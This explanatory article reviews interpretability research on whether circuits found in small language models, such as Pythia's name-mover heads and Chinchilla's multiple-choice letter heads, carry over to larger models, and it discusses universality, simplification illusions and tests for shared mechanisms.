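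1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads use this information to direct attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

To check each step, the researchers disabled the connections from the expected heads and divided the effect by the effect of disabling every head that could have supplied the same information. The expected heads usually accounted for more than half of the total effect, and for more than 70% in the last step. This was true in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest didn't use duplicate-token heads.

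The algorithm was more stable than the heads that carried it out. In Pythia-160M, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped after about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model could still do the task. A researcher who knew the small model's circuit would therefore know what kinds of head to look for in a larger model, but not where to find them.

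The number of components in a circuit tended to rise with model size. The correlations were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the four tasks, but they were calculated from only a few models, all from one family and trained on the same data.

Even within one model, a circuit found on one version of a task may not explain another version. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for variants of the same task typically shared 30% to 66% of their most important connections. Some circuits also failed on other variants. One task required a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track which details belonged to which entity. On one version of this task, the circuit found on that version recovered 93% of the model's performance, but a circuit found on another version recovered only 39%.

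### Multiple choice in a model with 70 billion parameters

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies methods developed on small models to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. The paper examines how the model, once it has determined the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, finds and outputs the matching letter.

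Of Chinchilla's 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct positive contributions to the correct letter's score. When the researchers copied these components' activations from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

Some of the heads carry information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads then use it to attend to the right label and copy the letter. Earlier work on induction heads might have suggested a different mechanism, in which the model moves each label to the text of its answer and later heads attend to that text to retrieve the letter.

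The researchers then tried to find out what information these heads use to choose a label. A head compares vectors of 128 numbers, and the researchers could reduce each vector to three numbers without hurting performance on ordinary questions. In these three dimensions, the four labels formed the corners of a tetrahedron. The researchers guessed that each corner stood for a position in a list, such as "second item".

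The reduced heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss when random letters such as O, E, B and P replaced the labels A, B, C and D. The information therefore seems to be partly about position and partly about the specific letters. The methods worked on a model hundreds of times larger than those used in most earlier studies, but they produced only a partial explanation.

### The argument from small to large

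Using a small model to explain a large one depends on an argument like this:

- Networks with similar data and training develop similar mechanisms.
- The small model has the behaviour that researchers want to explain in the large one.
- The mechanism behind that behaviour doesn't change as models grow.
- Therefore, an explanation of the small model also applies to the large one.

Olsson and colleagues defend a version of this argument. Their measurements looked much the same in small and large models, and they doubt that the mechanism could change between them without any of the measurements showing it. They also caution that a larger model has more heads, so it can contain mechanisms that a small model has no room for.

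The Pythia results support the premise that the models are trained similarly, but small differences in design can change a mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 has a second kind of induction head. In this kind, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token, such as "seven", and copies its position, and the induction head then attends one place further along. The models that Anthropic studied couldn't do this because they handled information about position differently.

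The training loss can also affect whether a finding holds in large models. Work on toy models had suggested that making a network's activations sparse enough would give each neuron a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues report that Anthropic tried this in language models and found that neurons could still have several meanings. They attribute the difference to the loss, since toy models usually minimise squared error, while language models minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the right token.

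Suppose there are four equally likely situations, each with its own correct next token, and a model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model gets that one right and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. If it is on in two, the model always has to guess between two tokens:

| Neuron is on in | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| one situation | ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82 | ¾ × ⅔ = 0.5 |
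| two situations | ln 2 = 0.69 | ½ = 0.5 |

Squared error doesn't favour either arrangement, but cross-entropy favours the one in which a neuron has two meanings. Korznikov and colleagues later found that limiting how many neurons are active makes them easier to describe, which partly supports the toy models.

Researchers can't use a small model to explain an ability it lacks. On multiple-choice questions, Chinchilla models with 1 and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, no better than guessing. The 70-billion-parameter model chose it 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better, at 32%, when scored on the text of the answers instead of the letters.

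Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is too hard for them. If they are right, researchers could train a small model specially for the task. But this would weaken the first premise, because the small and large models would no longer have similar training.

Mechanisms can change with model size. Yin and Steinhardt found that the main mechanism for few-shot learning in large models was less dominant in the smallest model. They say their results challenge strong versions of universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits. Month arithmetic is another example, since Llama uses ordinary addition instead of rotating around a 12-month clock.

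Increasing a model's size could also make it easier to explain. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which covers models with up to 4 billion parameters, raises the possibility that a larger model has enough capacity to give each task its own circuit and use it consistently across examples.

### Predicting a large model's circuit

Researchers can also test the argument by using a small model to predict which parts of a larger one matter. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, did this with Llama 3 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. They learned a table of weights, W, that links the small model's 528 components to the large model's 700:

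predicted importance in the large model = importance in the small model × W

They trained W on five tasks and used it to predict the important components for a sixth. To score a prediction, they kept only the highest-ranked components, measured how much of the model's performance remained, and averaged the result over different circuit sizes. Random rankings scored 0.25. The predictions averaged 0.44 over the six tasks, compared with 0.38 for a standard method applied directly to the larger model.

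This is encouraging, but the standard method was a weak baseline, scoring about the same as a random ranking on arithmetic. The researchers also trained W to preserve the large model's outputs, so W learned something from the large model itself. When they scrambled the small model's importance scores, the predictions still reached 0.40 on a set of easy science questions, compared with 0.47 using the real scores. On most of the other tasks, scrambling removed nearly all the benefit, so the small model usually contributed useful information.

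The predictions were worse when the models differed more in size, and much worse for Qwen2.5. Shao and colleagues conclude that small models can suggest where to look in larger ones. The method identifies important components but not what they do.

### Explanations that fail on new inputs

The argument also assumes that researchers have explained the small model correctly. They often begin by simplifying it, for instance by keeping only the directions in which its activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such simplified versions behave like the original.

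Researchers trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. An attention head in the second layer did this using lists of 32 numbers. The researchers simplified the model by keeping only the four most important directions in these lists, calculated from training examples. On arrangements of brackets that had occurred in training, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

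The four directions were enough for familiar inputs, but they left out information that the model used on others. In contrast, when the researchers made the head put all its attention on one position, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so someone who studied only this version would have overestimated how well the original handles deeper nesting.

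Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that they trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps tended to be larger when a prediction depended on using one piece of information precisely, as in matching brackets, and smaller when many nearby clues helped. This is a problem for interpretability research because many of its best-known successes involve tasks that require such precision.

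Chinchilla's answer labels follow the same pattern. Three numbers were enough to represent A, B, C and D, and the explanation looked complete until the researchers tried other letters. In a November 2026 post about neuron descriptions, testingthewaters argued that the choice of texts determines how hard the test is, and the same is true here. testingthewaters also suggested testing on tokens that make models behave strangely and on documents that developers emphasise late in training, such as system prompts, but reported no experiments. Many small research models have never had this later training, so they may not help much in explaining how a commercial model responds to such documents.

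### Do researchers choose tasks that are easy to explain?

A common criticism of work on small models is that researchers choose tasks where interpretation is likely to succeed. They tend to pick a task with a short algorithm that they already know or can guess, and then report that the network is interpretable. Such results are little evidence about behaviour for which nobody can write down an algorithm. Even on modular addition, many of Zhong and colleagues' networks used neither known method cleanly.

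The researchers often acknowledge the problem. Tigges and colleagues chose their four tasks partly because small models could do them, and think it quite possible that harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, would give different results. Lieberum and colleagues note that multiple choice, like the tasks in earlier successful studies, has an algorithmic part. They did not study the harder question of how Chinchilla knows the answer.

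Defenders of small models reply that they are useful for developing methods, even if their mechanisms don't carry over. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites sparse autoencoders as an example. Researchers started with a theory about features, tested it in toy models, and turned it into a tool for large ones. This is a good reason to study toy models, but the results on random networks show that researchers have to test the tool again at each size.

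Small models also make it easier to rule out faulty explanation methods. If a method gives the wrong answer in a network whose algorithm is known, there is little reason to trust it in a network whose algorithm is unknown. Success in a small network is weaker evidence than failure, because a larger network may have backup mechanisms and other mechanisms that the small one lacks.

### Testing whether two models share an explanation

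Sun and Toneva make the altered versions for their test by changing only the parts of each model outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the explanation the same. Model A's activations should be closer to an altered A's than to model B's if A and B work differently, but only about half the time if they work the same way. The score is 0 when the altered version is always closer, and 1 when it is closer half the time.

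To check the score, the researchers built transformers that used known algorithms to decide whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. They made 100 versions of each. Versions of the same algorithm scored high against each other, while the average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

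They then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with John and Mary. The average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B counted as equivalent, which agrees with Tigges and colleagues' analysis. Someone who wanted to understand how the larger model does this task could therefore study the smaller one, which has about a seventeenth as many parameters. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

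The test requires a circuit for each model, because the researchers must know which parts they can change safely. For a very large model, finding that circuit may take most of the effort. If the circuit is wrong, the altered versions may no longer work like the original.

Greenspan and colleagues propose a different approach, called scale-aware interpretability. By "scale" they mean the level of detail in a description, not the size of a network. They borrow the idea from renormalisation, a method in physics. To describe a magnet, for example, physicists can replace blocks of atoms with averages, work out which details still affect the behaviour of larger blocks, and ignore those whose influence shrinks.

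Features in a network also depend on the level of detail. A small autoencoder might have one feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein and Turing. Greenspan and colleagues want methods that find the levels of detail a network uses and put a limit on how much the discarded details could affect its behaviour. Such a limit would address the problem with the bracket models, where the discarded directions seemed unimportant until the inputs changed. So far the group has a research plan but no results, and has yet to establish what in a network should play the role of distance in a magnet.
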